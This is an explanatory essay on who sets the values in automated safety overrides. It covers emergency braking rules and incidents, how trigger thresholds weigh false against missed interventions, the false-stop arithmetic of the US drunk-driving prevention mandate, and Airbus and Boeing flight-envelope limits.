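# Whose values are built into automated safety overrides, and how they can be contested

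## What a safety override is and where values enter it

A safety override is an automatic action that blocks, changes or replaces an operator's command to prevent harm. The operator is whoever is giving the machine commands, such as a pilot, a driver, a wheelchair user, a patient with an insulin pump or someone typing to a chatbot. The override that most people now encounter is automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when its sensors detect an obstacle ahead and the driver does not react.

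Two people complained to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, about incidents in February 2026, but nobody has verified their accounts. One said she was parking a new Tesla Model Y at about 10 miles per hour when she pressed the brake but the car kept going. It ran over a parking bump and struck a bench before the emergency braking stopped it short of a wall (NHTSA, 2026). The other, who owns a Honda Accord, complained in March that the car had braked hard as its driver passed under a bridge, and blamed the bridge's dark shadow on the road. The owner said this had happened at two places in town, and that at one of them the car behind had nearly run into the Honda (NHTSA, 2026).

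The Honda's driver wanted to carry on, but the car braked. The Tesla case is less simple because a driver's command can differ from her intention. The driver wanted to stop. If her foot was on the accelerator, a slip common enough that the United Nations has written a rule about it, then the car went against her command and did what she wanted. The person in the car behind the Honda gave no command but still bore much of the risk. That person is a third party, meaning someone who does not operate the machine but bears the risk of the operator's command or of the override. A pedestrian in front of the car is also a third party.

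A safety override lets a machine overrule a person. The more familiar question about automation is when a person should be able to overrule a machine, by switching it off or reversing its decision, and that question arises here only when the operator tries to cancel the override. A person who overrules a machine can give reasons afterwards, but the reasons for a machine's override lie with the engineers and regulators who chose its settings long before, without knowing who would be driving or what would be on the road.

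### From sensor to record

An override has six steps: it senses the situation, predicts harm, compares the prediction with a trigger threshold, acts, hands control back, and records what happened. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), an international standard for emergency braking in cars and vans, makes most of these steps concrete.

The sensors are typically cameras and radar. Prediction can be as simple as dividing the distance to the target by the closing speed, which is how the regulation defines time to collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, that is 28 metres from a stationary one has two seconds left. The trigger threshold is the estimated probability or severity of harm at which the override acts. The regulation specifies the results required and leaves the threshold to the manufacturer. In the 2020 text, a car approaching a stationary car on a dry road at 40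 km/h must stop without touching it, while one approaching at 60 km/h may still hit it at 35 km/h. The system must command braking of at least 5 metres per second squared, and if it can predict the collision early enough, it must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before braking starts. Ignoring the lag in the brakes, the speed and braking figures imply that a car that only just complied would begin braking at a time to collision of about 1.1 seconds.

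The system may stop braking and return control to the driver once the danger has passed. The driver must also be able to interrupt the braking with a "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. A separate regulation, No. 160, covers the recording.

Most of this loop appears in an early proposal written for the engineering society SAE, *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009). Atkins argued that the human operator should remain the ultimate authority until grave risk arises, and that the automation should then step in only to restore a safe state. To do so, it has to monitor the vehicle continually, predict near-term risk, compute a way out, warn the operator if there is time, and act just before the risk passes the "grave" threshold. Atkins worked through two kinds of aircraft emergency,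 a flyable aircraft heading for the ground and an aircraft with damage or a failure, and then discussed how the technology might carry over to road vehicles.

The advantage of acting late is that the operator keeps control for as long as possible and the system gathers more evidence before it interferes. But acting late also leaves a smaller margin, as the permitted 35 km/h impact shows. The scheme also depends on what "grave" means. When an aircraft is about to hit a hillside, there is little to dispute, because the pilot wants to avoid the crash too and nobody gains from it. On a busy road, braking can protect one person and endanger another, so somebody has to decide how much risk, and to whom, counts as grave.

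### Warnings, soft limits, hard limits and lockouts

Interventions differ in how much control they leave to the operator. A warning, such as the alert before emergency braking, does not change the operator's command. With a soft limit, the machine resists or warns the operator, who can still go past the limit. Emergency braking under UN rules is a soft limit because the driver can cancel it by pressing hard on the accelerator. The corresponding rule for trucks and buses, published on EUR-Lex, also lets the driver take over "at any time through a conscious action".

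The operator cannot exceed a hard limit while the system is working normally. The flight computers of an Airbus airliner, in their normal mode, keep the aircraft from stalling however far back the pilot pulls the stick. A lockout stops the machine from being used at all until a condition is met. The brake-shift interlock, which dates from the 1980s, keeps an automatic car in Park until the driver presses the brake. A petitioner recently cited it as a model in asking the US regulator to make Tesla's cars also require a press of the brake before shifting into reverse. EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026) reports that the agency found the cars behaved as designed.

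The same hardware can impose either kind of limit. With identical brakes and sensors, the limit is soft if pressing the accelerator cancels the braking and hard otherwise.

### False and missed interventions

An override can fail in two ways. A false intervention is one that acts when there was no danger, as with the bridge shadow, and a missed intervention is a failure to act when there was danger. Both kinds of error depend on where the threshold is set. Some shadows and obstacles look much alike to the sensors, so the software's scores for harmless and dangerous scenes overlap, and any threshold will misclassify some of them.

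Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet of cars meets 100 real impending collisions and a million harmless scenes. With a high threshold, the cars brake for 80 of the real collisions and 50 of the harmless scenes. With a lower threshold, they brake for 95 of the real collisions and 1,000 of the harmless scenes. Lowering the threshold therefore gets a response to 15 more real collisions but causes 950 more false interventions. Because real danger is rare, even a small error rate on harmless scenes produces many false alarms. Decision theory has a formula for where to put the threshold, but somebody must first put a number on how bad each kind of error is.

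Electrek's *Chevy Equinox EV driver nearly gets ‘whiplash’ over touchy auto braking* describes how a General Motors automatic braking feature stopped a car dead, apparently for a shadow, while its driver was backing up to the garage. Several owners said they had switched the feature off, but a few others said it had kept them from hitting running dogs and other things they had not seen.

The trade-off holds only while the sensors and software stay the same. Carmakers made this point in their own interest when the US government tightened its braking standard. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024) reports their warning and the remedy, sensors that will stay expensive until makers produce them at scale. Tesla may have made the trade-off worse by removing radar. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) investigated Teslas that slowed for no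 visible reason under cruise control, which the agency treats as distinct from emergency braking. Some of the complaint data coincided with the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports have since fallen to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The agency identified no collisions.

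Heavy trucks have a worse record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports of possible false braking in an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks, 24 of them involving a crash and one a death. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about five miles per hour. A rival supplier's system on the same models drew far fewer claims, so design evidently matters. But a count of false interventions cannot show whether the rival's system also misses more real obstacles, and people seldom complain about a failure to brake when they never knew the truck should have braked.

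Even the label "false" can be disputed. When NHTSA examined 412 reports about two Honda models in its *Forward Collision Avoidance* inquiry, Honda responded that some customers may not have adequately understood the system.

### What accurate sensors leave open

Suppose the sensors were perfect, and no car ever braked for a shadow again. Four choices would remain.

One value judgment is whose harm counts. If a dog runs out while a lorry is close behind, the car may detect both correctly, but someone must already have decided whether it brakes. Where only the operator is at risk, the override is paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Most cases on the road involve other people, and the rules do not treat them alike. Under the 2020 text of Regulation No. 152, a car travelling at 40 km/h must stop short of a stationary car but may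 hit a crossing pedestrian at 25 km/h. This is probably partly because a pedestrian enters the car's path late, and a system that braked early for everyone near a kerb would often brake needlessly. That is a reason for a compromise, but the pedestrian bears the resulting risk. The figures for pedestrians also apply only in good light, although the system must not switch off or drastically change its behaviour in the dark. The text did not cover cyclists, but by June 2020 the drafters had a working text to add them, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152*.

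Values also enter in how the two errors are weighed. Even perfect sensing of the present would not remove these errors, because an override acts on a forecast. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), asks how a vehicle could know at once what another driver is about to do. Smith thinks the debate about whom a car should kill in a crash is overblown, and would have cars follow weighted general rules: slow down, avoid humans, avoid obstacles, stay in the lane. That seems the right place to look, but the weights are value judgements too, and they apply every day, while the crash dilemma hardly ever arises. One such judgement appears in the introduction to Regulation No. 152, which says that false braking should not be so frequent that drivers switch the system off. On that reasoning, the harm in a false intervention is the loss of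 future protection. NHTSA's truck inquiry describes a different harm from the same kind of error, a hazard to other motorists.

Whether drivers should be able to cancel automatic emergency braking became a practical dispute after a crash in Paris. On 11 December 2021, a taxi driver's Tesla began emergency braking, probably unnecessarily. France's land-transport accident investigators, in BEA-TT's *Rapport d’enquête technique sur l’accident d’un véhicule électrique* (2024), concluded that he probably mistook the braking for an electric car's ordinary drag and pressed hard on the accelerator without realising it. This cancelled the braking, and the car accelerated. He panicked, kept his foot down, and hit and killed a cyclist at 118 km/h. The investigators found that the main cause was his failure to understand that he was on the wrong pedal. They listed the accelerator's ability to cancel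 the braking as a contributing factor and recommended removing it.

The French ministry's energy and climate directorate (DGEC, 2025) refused, answering that a safety system must not be able to stop a driver from controlling the vehicle by conscious actions. It proposed a narrower change, under which pressing the pedal could count as an interruption only if the driver was aware of the braking as well as of any emergency. The carmakers' association OICA sided with the drivers at a UN meeting recorded in UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). It pointed out that the accelerator is one of the ways to suppress unwanted braking, and doubted that a crash at 140 km/h in a city was mainly about the braking rule. The Tesla cruise-control complaints give the first point some support, since those drivers typically used the accelerator to get out of a false intervention. A hard limit might have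 saved the cyclist, but it would also leave a driver on a motorway, with traffic behind, unable to cancel braking for a shadow. The UN working party has since approved a proposal for a group to revise the regulation, according to UNECE's *GRVA Meeting on Information Sharing to Improve AEBS Reliability* (2026).

The dispute is about what the driver means, so a better view of the road would not settle it. *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, from UN News, describes a newer UN rule that has the car suppress sudden acceleration when an object is close in front or behind. As of May 2026, no vehicle had been certified under the rule, according to UNECE's *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026). A hard press on the accelerator is therefore a deliberate veto under one UN regulation but may be a slip under another. Research on how fast people move the pedal, on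 which Korea presented interim work in May 2026, may help to tell the two apart, but someone will still have to decide what the car does when a press could be either.

The remaining choice is what the makers disclose and what the machine records. Contestability, the practical ability of affected people to challenge an automated decision or the rule behind it and have it changed, depends heavily on this choice. Under Regulation No. 160, a car's event recorder keeps at most five seconds before a crash for some kinds of data, and need sample some of them, such as forward acceleration, only twice a second. The Paris investigators asked for thirty seconds and ten samples a second. DGEC agreed that more would be useful and said the limit came partly from some manufacturers' decision to put the recorder on the airbag computer, which had little memory. In a written question of July 2025, *Rupture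 d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, the French member of parliament Romain Daubié added that manufacturers' proprietary tools usually lock the data, so a driver cannot prove a false intervention without the maker's consent or a court case.

Daubié was thinking of a constituent's crash on the A40 motorway in April 2025. The driver, Joanna Peyrache, told The Connexion (*‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*) that her Peugeot braked to a standstill on a clear road and the vehicle behind ran into it. The police asked for a technical appraisal, but the prosecutor's office declined, so nobody has established why the car stopped. Peyrache said her insurer cared only that another car had hit hers. The other driver's insurance paid.

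## How the trigger threshold weighs one harm against another

The right trigger threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, M the cost of a missed intervention and F the cost of a false one. If the machine does nothing, the expected cost is pM. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because 1 − p is the chance that there was no danger and the machine has interfered for nothing. Acting is the cheaper course when

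pM > (1 − p)F.

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the machine should act when p exceeds the threshold F / (F + M). The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If the two errors are equally bad, the machine should act when danger is more likely than not. If a missed intervention is 99 times as bad as a false one, it should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

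Anyone who learns the threshold can also work out the relative weights and ask who chose them. A threshold of t implies that F is t / (1 − t) times M, so an engineer who lets a brake act only above a probability of 0.9 treats a false intervention as nine times as bad as a missed one, whether or not anybody at the company ever discussed it in those terms. That ratio might be reasonable for hard braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind, but it would be difficult to defend outside a school.

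### What the formula takes for granted

The simple formula holds only if a correct intervention prevents the whole harm and does none itself. If the intervention prevents only a share e of the harm, and does harm C even when the danger is real, the threshold becomes F / (F + eM − C). When M is nine times F, the simple formula gives a threshold of 10%, but the threshold rises to about 18% if braking prevents only half the harm and C is zero. If C is larger than eM, the machine should not act even when the danger is certain, because intervening does more harm than it prevents.

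Somebody must also put both harms on one scale. Regulators do this routinely. NHTSA's figures on drunk driving, for example, value a death at about $14.1 million. People who object to such prices can rank harms in a fixed order instead, so that no number of delays ever outweighs a death. But M and F often fall on different people, which is a problem even for those who accept the prices. A woman deciding for herself can trade her own delay against her own risk of injury. When a sober driver bears F and a stranger in another car bears M, the ratio sets how much harm to one counts against harm to the other. Neither of them agreed to that ratio, and the formula cannot show that it is fair.

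The most easily overlooked assumption is that p is a true probability, meaning that nine in ten of the cases where the machine computes 0.9 are dangerous. Sensors supply only a score or a reading, and the probability of danger it implies depends on how common the danger was to begin with. If engineers set the threshold on the raw score, the same setting will imply quite different weights outside a bar on Saturday night and on a commuter road on Tuesday morning.

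### The American drunk-driving mandate

This matters for a lockout that the United States has been trying to introduce since 2021. In Section 24220 of that year's Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, Congress told NHTSA to write a safety standard requiring new passenger cars to carry "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology". The technology can monitor the driver's performance to identify whether he "may be impaired", detect whether his blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, or do both. If it finds either, it must "prevent or limit" the car's operation.

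The final rule was due in November 2024. Congress allowed an extension of up to three years but required NHTSA to explain the delay annually. NHTSA gave its explanation in February, in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). The agency remains committed to a standard and believes that mature technology would greatly improve road safety. But it has found no product on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, meaning without requiring occupants to do anything. The requirement that detection be passive rules out the interlocks that many convicted drunk drivers must blow into before the engine will start.

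One group of sensors is meant to measure alcohol. A breath sensor samples the air the driver exhales, and a touch sensor shines light into the skin of a finger. NHTSA has worked on both since 2008 with a carmakers' body, the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, in the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety programme. Several states have trialled breath sensors in government vehicles, but these are a "directed" version that does not yet work passively. Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* notes that the programme's website still promises consumer cars by 2024.

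The other group infers impairment from behaviour. A camera tracks the driver's eyes and face, and the car's data show whether it is drifting in its lane. Cameras are already common in cars with driver assistance, but NHTSA found that most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness. The agency knew of one announcement of an alcohol-detecting camera system for production vehicles.

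Besides the problem of accuracy, US law requires a safety standard to come with an objective test, so that a manufacturer can know in advance whether a car will pass. For breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car yet has a sensor to try it on. For cameras, someone would have to devise a test for drunken eye movements.

NHTSA also has to decide what the car should do once it has detected a drunk driver. Before the car moves, keeping it still is probably effective. Once it is moving, the intervention can no longer be assumed harmless, because stopping in a traffic lane may cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. In the formula, C is small in a driveway and large on a motorway, so the threshold ought to be higher once the car is moving.

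Congress asked for accuracy but left the regulator, NHTSA, to decide how certain a detection system's result must be before the car acts on it. NHTSA says it has made no final determination, so nobody has yet decided how many sober drivers it is acceptable to stop in order to stop one drunk driver.

### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

NHTSA cites an estimate that Americans make 227 billion driving trips a year, and a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimate that they drove while impaired by alcohol 127 million times in 2020. On those figures, about one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk driver. If every car had a device that was right 99.9% of the time, for sober and drunk drivers alike, it would stop nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips, but also one in a thousand sober trips, or about 227 million. Roughly 64% of the trips it stopped would have a sober driver.

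For only one stop in ten to be false, the device must let about 99.994% of sober trips go ahead. The table shows how the share of false stops changes with the error rate on sober trips, assuming the device catches 99.9% of drunk trips in every case.

| Sober trips wrongly stopped | False stops a year | False stops a day | Share of stops that hit sober drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 620,000 | 64% |
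| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 62,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 16,000 | 14 million | 39,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 6,200 | 2% |

These numbers are higher than the ones in the public debate. NHTSA wrote that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both kinds, but multiplying its own figures gives hundreds of millions. The agency didn't show its calculation, and may have had in mind the first years of a mandate, when only a small share of cars would carry the device. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, also gave a low estimate. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that the group told regulators a false positive on one trip in 10,000 could inconvenience thousands of sober drivers each day. With every car equipped, the number would be about 62,000.

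The count of drunk trips is the least reliable number in the calculation. The CDC bases such estimates on a telephone survey that asks adults how often in the past month they drove after perhaps having too much to drink. The answers depend on memory and candour, and they do not correspond neatly to a blood alcohol level of 0.08. In addition, 2020 was an unusual year for driving, and the estimate of trips comes from a survey two years later. If the true number of drunk trips were twice as high, the share of false stops at 99.9% accuracy would fall from 64% to 47%, so nearly half the stops would still involve sober people.

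NHTSA knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to 99.9%. Proving the higher figures would also take a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a device wrongly stops fewer than one sober trip in 16,000, testers would need about 48,000 sober trips without a single false stop. *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment* (Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera with police officers by having 36 adults drive a simulator sober and at four levels of breath alcohol. An experiment of that size is large enough for such a comparison but too small to establish an error rate of one in 16,000.

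### Putting a price on the two errors

When the 99.9% device flags a driver, the probability that he is drunk is about 36%, so most of the drivers it stops are sober. Under the formula, stopping him is still the right choice if missing a drunk driver is at least 1.8 times as bad as stopping a sober one, because the threshold is then below 36%.

NHTSA's figures allow a rough estimate of M. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes in which at least one driver was at or above the legal limit, and the agency puts the cost to society of deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion. Dividing that cost by 127 million episodes gives about $1,300 for each drunk trip. At a probability of 36%, the two harms balance when a false stop costs about $730. The cost is well below that if a sober driver loses twenty minutes or pays for a taxi, and the device would then be worth having even though most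 of its stops were mistakes. The cost is far above $730 if she loses her job or cannot get to a hospital.

The same comparison can be made without dollars. The device would stop about 18,000 sober drivers for every death in the 2023 total. Some people will think this is clearly worth it and others will find it intolerable, even if they all do the arithmetic correctly.

The $1,300 figure leaves out injuries and damage, which would raise it. It also assumes that stopping the car prevents the death, but a determined drinker might take an older car, which would lower it. And it is an average across all drunk drivers, who are not equally dangerous. The driver who killed the family after whom Congress named the law had a blood alcohol level almost four times the limit, and he was surely a greater danger than someone at 0.081.

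The 12,429 deaths include drunk drivers who died in their own crashes. For them, the override is paternalistic. Someone who thinks the state should not protect adults from their own choices would leave those drivers out of M but still count passengers and people in other vehicles. With fewer deaths in M, the acceptable harm from a false stop would be lower. The choice of whom to count therefore changes the threshold, even if the sensor stays the same.

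What counts as a false stop is also unsettled. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a notice asking for public comment, distinguishes drunk driving, which means driving at or above the legal limit, from alcohol-impaired driving, which can begin at lower levels. Stopping a driver at 0.06 whose reactions have slowed is an error under the part of Section 24220 that concerns blood alcohol, but it may be correct under the part that concerns performance. The same is true of stopping a nurse who is driving home exhausted after a night shift, since the notice counts drowsiness as a form of impairment. Much of the error that NHTSA worries about lies close to the limit, where stopping a driver at 0.079 counts as a false stop even though he is hardly safer than one at 0.081. That seems less bad than locking out someone who has not had a drink.

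### Who would bear the errors

Rana Abbas Taylor lost her sister, her brother-in-law, a nephew and two nieces in January 2019, when a drunk driver hit their car in Lexington, Kentucky. The law's short name, the HALT Drunk Driving Act, honours them. She told the Associated Press, in the story The Independent carried, that when manufacturers ask for more time, families hear that more people must die before anyone fixes the problem. Delay is also a choice of threshold, because a car with no device has, in effect, a threshold of 100%, and every drunk driver who sets off is a missed intervention.

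Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which helped draft the law, made a stronger claim in a statement reported in Dallas Observer's *Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech*, saying that the law affects only people who choose to drive while illegally drunk or high. That would be true if the device never made a mistake, but with any device now in prospect, most of the people affected could be sober. Sheila Lockwood, MADD's national ambassador, whose son was killed by a drunk driver in 2018, asked the paper what there was to lose, and the law's opponents have offered several answers.

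Representative Keith Self of Texas imagined a woman fleeing an attacker and an injured farmer, each unable to start a car that has wrongly identified them as drunk. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky described a mother whose car shuts down after she swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. Massie's example applies to systems that monitor driving, not to breath sensors. Self's examples are harder to answer, and the woman's is harder still if she really has been drinking. Driving would be dangerous, but staying might be more dangerous, in which case C exceeds eM and the car should let her go. A more accurate sensor would not help her. An emergency release would, though drunk drivers without an emergency could use it too.

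Blaze Media's opinion column *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* says a system might mistake diabetes, neurological disorders, prescription drugs or fatigue for drunkenness. The column cites no tests, but the worry has some support from the regulator, NHTSA, which in its 2024 notice listed telling one kind of impairment from another among the unsolved problems.

At 99.9% accuracy, sober drivers who make a thousand trips a year would average one false stop each, but the errors would not be spread evenly among them. A man whose illness makes his eyes move like a drunk's might find that his car will not start morning after morning, while his neighbours never notice that they have the device. A national accuracy figure would not show this. To detect and limit the problem, a regulator would have to require separate error rates for people with such conditions and decide how high the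 worst rate may be.

The column also complains that federal law provides no way out of a lockout: no appeal, no time limit and no human review. This is true of the definition in Section 24220, which covers what the car must detect and do but not how a lockout ends. NHTSA could still provide a way out in the standard, which it has not yet written. This matters because the length of the lockout is a large part of F. A car that allows another test after five minutes does little harm to most sober drivers, while one that stays locked overnight does a lot. Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026) reports that Massie has asked whether a driver would appeal by pressing a button on the dashboard or by talking to an AI, and nobody can answer that yet.

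Privacy does not fit into F, because every trip involves some loss of it, not only the false stops. Spread over 227 billion trips, the $165 billion comes to about 73 cents a trip, so even a small dislike of being watched, if everyone shared it, could outweigh a large saving in lives. The size of the loss depends on the design. MADD opposes any system that collects, stores or sells driver data, according to Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026), and Robert Strassburger, president of the carmakers' coalition that works with NHTSA, said in 2022 that the data would never leave the vehicle. Advocates quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024) also face suspicion over privacy, and the site points out that such cameras generally act as sensors and do not store the images. But a promise about the design is weaker than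 a rule, and the Dallas Observer notes that the section of the law mandating the technology does not address data collection. Jalopnik adds that some carmakers have already sold drivers' data to third parties, which gives drivers a reason to want a rule.

### Fewer false stops, or cheaper ones

A regulator need not require the same accuracy for sober and drunk drivers. A device that caught only half of drunk trips but stopped just one sober trip in 100,000 would still stop more than 60 million drunk trips a year, and only about 3% of its stops would be false. A manufacturer could move closer to those rates by having the device act only on readings far above the limit, where the sensor is less likely to be wrong and the driver is more likely to kill someone. But families like Abbas Taylor's would have to accept that many drunk drivers would still be able to drive. The statute may also not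 allow this approach, because it refers to detecting alcohol at the legal limit.

Combining sensors could help more. If two devices each wrongly flag one sober trip in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong together only once in a million trips. That would reduce 227 million false stops to about 227,000. Section 24220 expressly allows a combination, and the National Law Review reports that NHTSA plans to build and test a prototype monitor that fuses data from several sources. However, sensors that err for different reasons can still err on the same trip. A tired designated driver with three drunk friends in the car could set off both a breath sensor that picks up the passengers' alcohol and a camera that misreads the driver's tired eyes, and a second test five minutes later would give the same result.

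Massie favours leaving ordinary drivers alone and putting interlocks in the cars of people with drunk-driving convictions. The base rates support him up to a point. If, to invent a figure, convicted drivers would be drunk on one trip in fifty, the 99.9% device would be wrong in about 5% of its stops instead of 64%, with the same sensor. These drivers have also had a court hearing first. NHTSA regards interlocks as proven for this group and supports state laws on them. But interlocks limited to this group cannot stop a drunk driver who has never been convicted, and a driver's first offence may be a fatal crash.

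The European Union has chosen milder interventions. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to have systems that warn a driver who seems drowsy or distracted. For alcohol, it requires only a standard interface that makes it easier to fit an interlock later. The required monitoring does not stop the car or keep it from starting. A false warning does so little harm that the threshold can be low. If a false stop and a missed drunk driver were equally bad, a lockout should act when the probability that the driver is drunk reaches 50%. If a false warning did a hundredth as much harm as a false stop, and a correct warning prevented a fifth as much harm as a correct lockout, the warning should sound at about 5%.

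The fifth is the doubtful number. A drowsy driver who hears a chime may well pull over, but a drunk driver who has already decided to drive has less reason to obey a dashboard light. NHTSA still announced in a 2026 notice that it would seek approval for a study to develop and evaluate such a light. A warning light alone would not satisfy Section 24220, because it does not prevent or limit driving, although "limit" might allow something milder than a car that will not start.

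### Congress and the missing rule

In January 2026 Massie and two other Republicans, Scott Perry and Chip Roy, proposed to cut off funding for the mandate. The House rejected their amendment by 268 votes to 164. Reason counts 57 Republicans among those who voted against it, and Blaze Media names four Democrats who voted for it. Massie had told the House that the dashboard would become "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". The alcohol industry, a less expected defender, also supports the law. Chris Swonger of the Distilled Spirits Council called talk of a "kill switch" a scare tactic. The burden of false stops would fall on drivers and carmakers rather than distillers.

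The law does not create a button with which the government could disable any car, as Jalopnik explains, but the phrase "kill switch" has confused the argument by suggesting one. Lauren Fix, a car journalist who criticizes the mandate, concedes this in Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). Perry replies that a car able to shut itself down is only a short technical step from one that somebody else can shut down. That is a fair concern about security, and NHTSA lists cybersecurity among the issues it must resolve before proposing a rule. But it has little to do with the better documented objection, which is how often the car would be wrong.

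In April, Roy submitted a one-sentence repeal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27 Offered by Mr. Roy of Texas* (2026), to add to a bill on foreign surveillance. Representative Burlison of Missouri drafted another in May, in the House Transportation Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (2026). Opponents had more success in June with a spending bill. The House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment to prevent NHTSA from implementing Section 24220 while preserving money for research on driver safety, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) describes the amendment as a block on funds for developing the rule.

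Congress has overturned an unpopular lockout before, the seat-belt interlock of 1974, but a committee vote alone does not make law. In early July, the law firm Steptoe wrote in *The Topline* (2026) that Congress would almost certainly need a stopgap measure in September because it was running out of time to pass the spending bills.

NHTSA is still analysing the more than 3,000 comments it received on its 2024 notice. According to Blaze Media, the government's regulatory agenda for 2026 lists the technology at the pre-rule stage, and by late October the agency had not formally proposed anything. Once it issues a final rule, the law generally gives carmakers another two to three years to comply.

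## Hard limits, soft limits and who has the last word

A trigger threshold determines when an override acts, but not what happens if the operator disagrees. Aircraft makers have argued about this since the 1980s. Airbus and Boeing both build fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers relay the pilot's commands to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. These computers can block a dangerous command, and the two companies have taken different views on whether they should.

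### Pulling past 2.5 g

The limit on load shows the difference most clearly. In level flight the wings carry the aircraft's weight, or 1 g. When a pilot pulls the nose up sharply, they carry a multiple of it, and airliners have a design limit of 2.5 g. On a fly-by-wire Airbus this limit is hard, so a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets at most 2.5 g. On a Boeing 777 it is soft, so a pilot nearing it gets warnings and the controls become heavier, but he can pull past it. According to an older article in Aviation Today, he can pull 5 g if he believes that is necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

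An airliner's structure has a 50% safety margin above its 2.5 g limit, so it should survive about 3.75 g. Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who ran aircraft evaluation programmes for the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, wanted pilots to be able to use that margin. He argued that pulling too hard might damage the aircraft, but less than hitting the ground would.

A rough calculation shows how much height a pilot saves by pulling 3.5 g instead of 2.5 g. At 2.5 g, 1 g holds the aircraft up and the other 1.5 g bends its path upwards. At 3.5 g, 2.5 g bends the path. The height lost while levelling out is roughly inversely proportional to that remainder, so pulling 3.5 g cuts the loss by about 40%. For an aircraft descending at 20 degrees and 150 metres per second, the loss falls from about 92 metres to 55, a saving of about 37 metres (120 feet). According to Aviation Today, only 100 feet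 separates survival from death in most crashes of this kind.

But the wings can produce that much lift only at high speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft needs about 1.6 times its stalling speed to reach 2.5 g, and nearly 1.9 times to reach 3.5 g. Airliners typically approach an airport at about 1.3 times stalling speed. At that speed the wing would stall at about 1.7 g, so neither company's load limit would matter.

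John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, defended the hard limit by arguing that it lets pilots get more out of the aircraft. When the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers hold the best angle for climbing, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust. Airbus said pilots lose less height this way than by manoeuvring manually. An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career. If fear of stalling or breaking the aircraft makes most pilots stop short of 2.5 g, the hard limit gives them more performance than the soft one. Flight trials could test whether most pilots do stop short, but neither man cited any in the article.

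Supporters of the soft limit point to a 1985 accident over the Pacific involving a China Airlines Boeing 747SP. The crew had shut down an engine, and the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further and disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and dropped from 40,000 feet to 9,000 in two minutes. The crew exceeded 5 g during the recovery, which tore off large parts of the tail, but they landed in San Francisco.

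The 747SP predates fly-by-wire, so its pilots had neither hard nor soft limits. Their survival shows that the airframe was stronger than its rating, but not that they needed more than a steady 2.5 g to recover. A little more damage to the tail might have killed everyone on board. Lauber replied that, earlier in the flight, an A340's low-speed protection would have let the aircraft descend to keep its speed, and the upset would never have developed. He conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

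As a compromise for those circumstances, Rogers proposed a switch on the stick that would raise the limit to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with another. Other manufacturers already had similar controls. A 777 pilot can take direct control with a single guarded switch, and one Embraer jet has a button that disables the device that pushes the nose down before a stall. Lauber objected that an extra half g could turn an incipient stall into a real one, and that Airbus had no data for training pilots to use Rogers's switch. A switch that raised only the load limit and kept the stall protection would meet his first objection. The lack of data is harder to overcome, because pilots would need the switch so rarely that evidence on its use would come mostly from simulators.

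### The 89% figure

Airbus now credits its flight envelope protection, which limits angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and load, with an 89% fall in accidents where pilots lose control in flight, for the latest generations of commercial aircraft that have it. The company gives no baseline, period or method for the figure.

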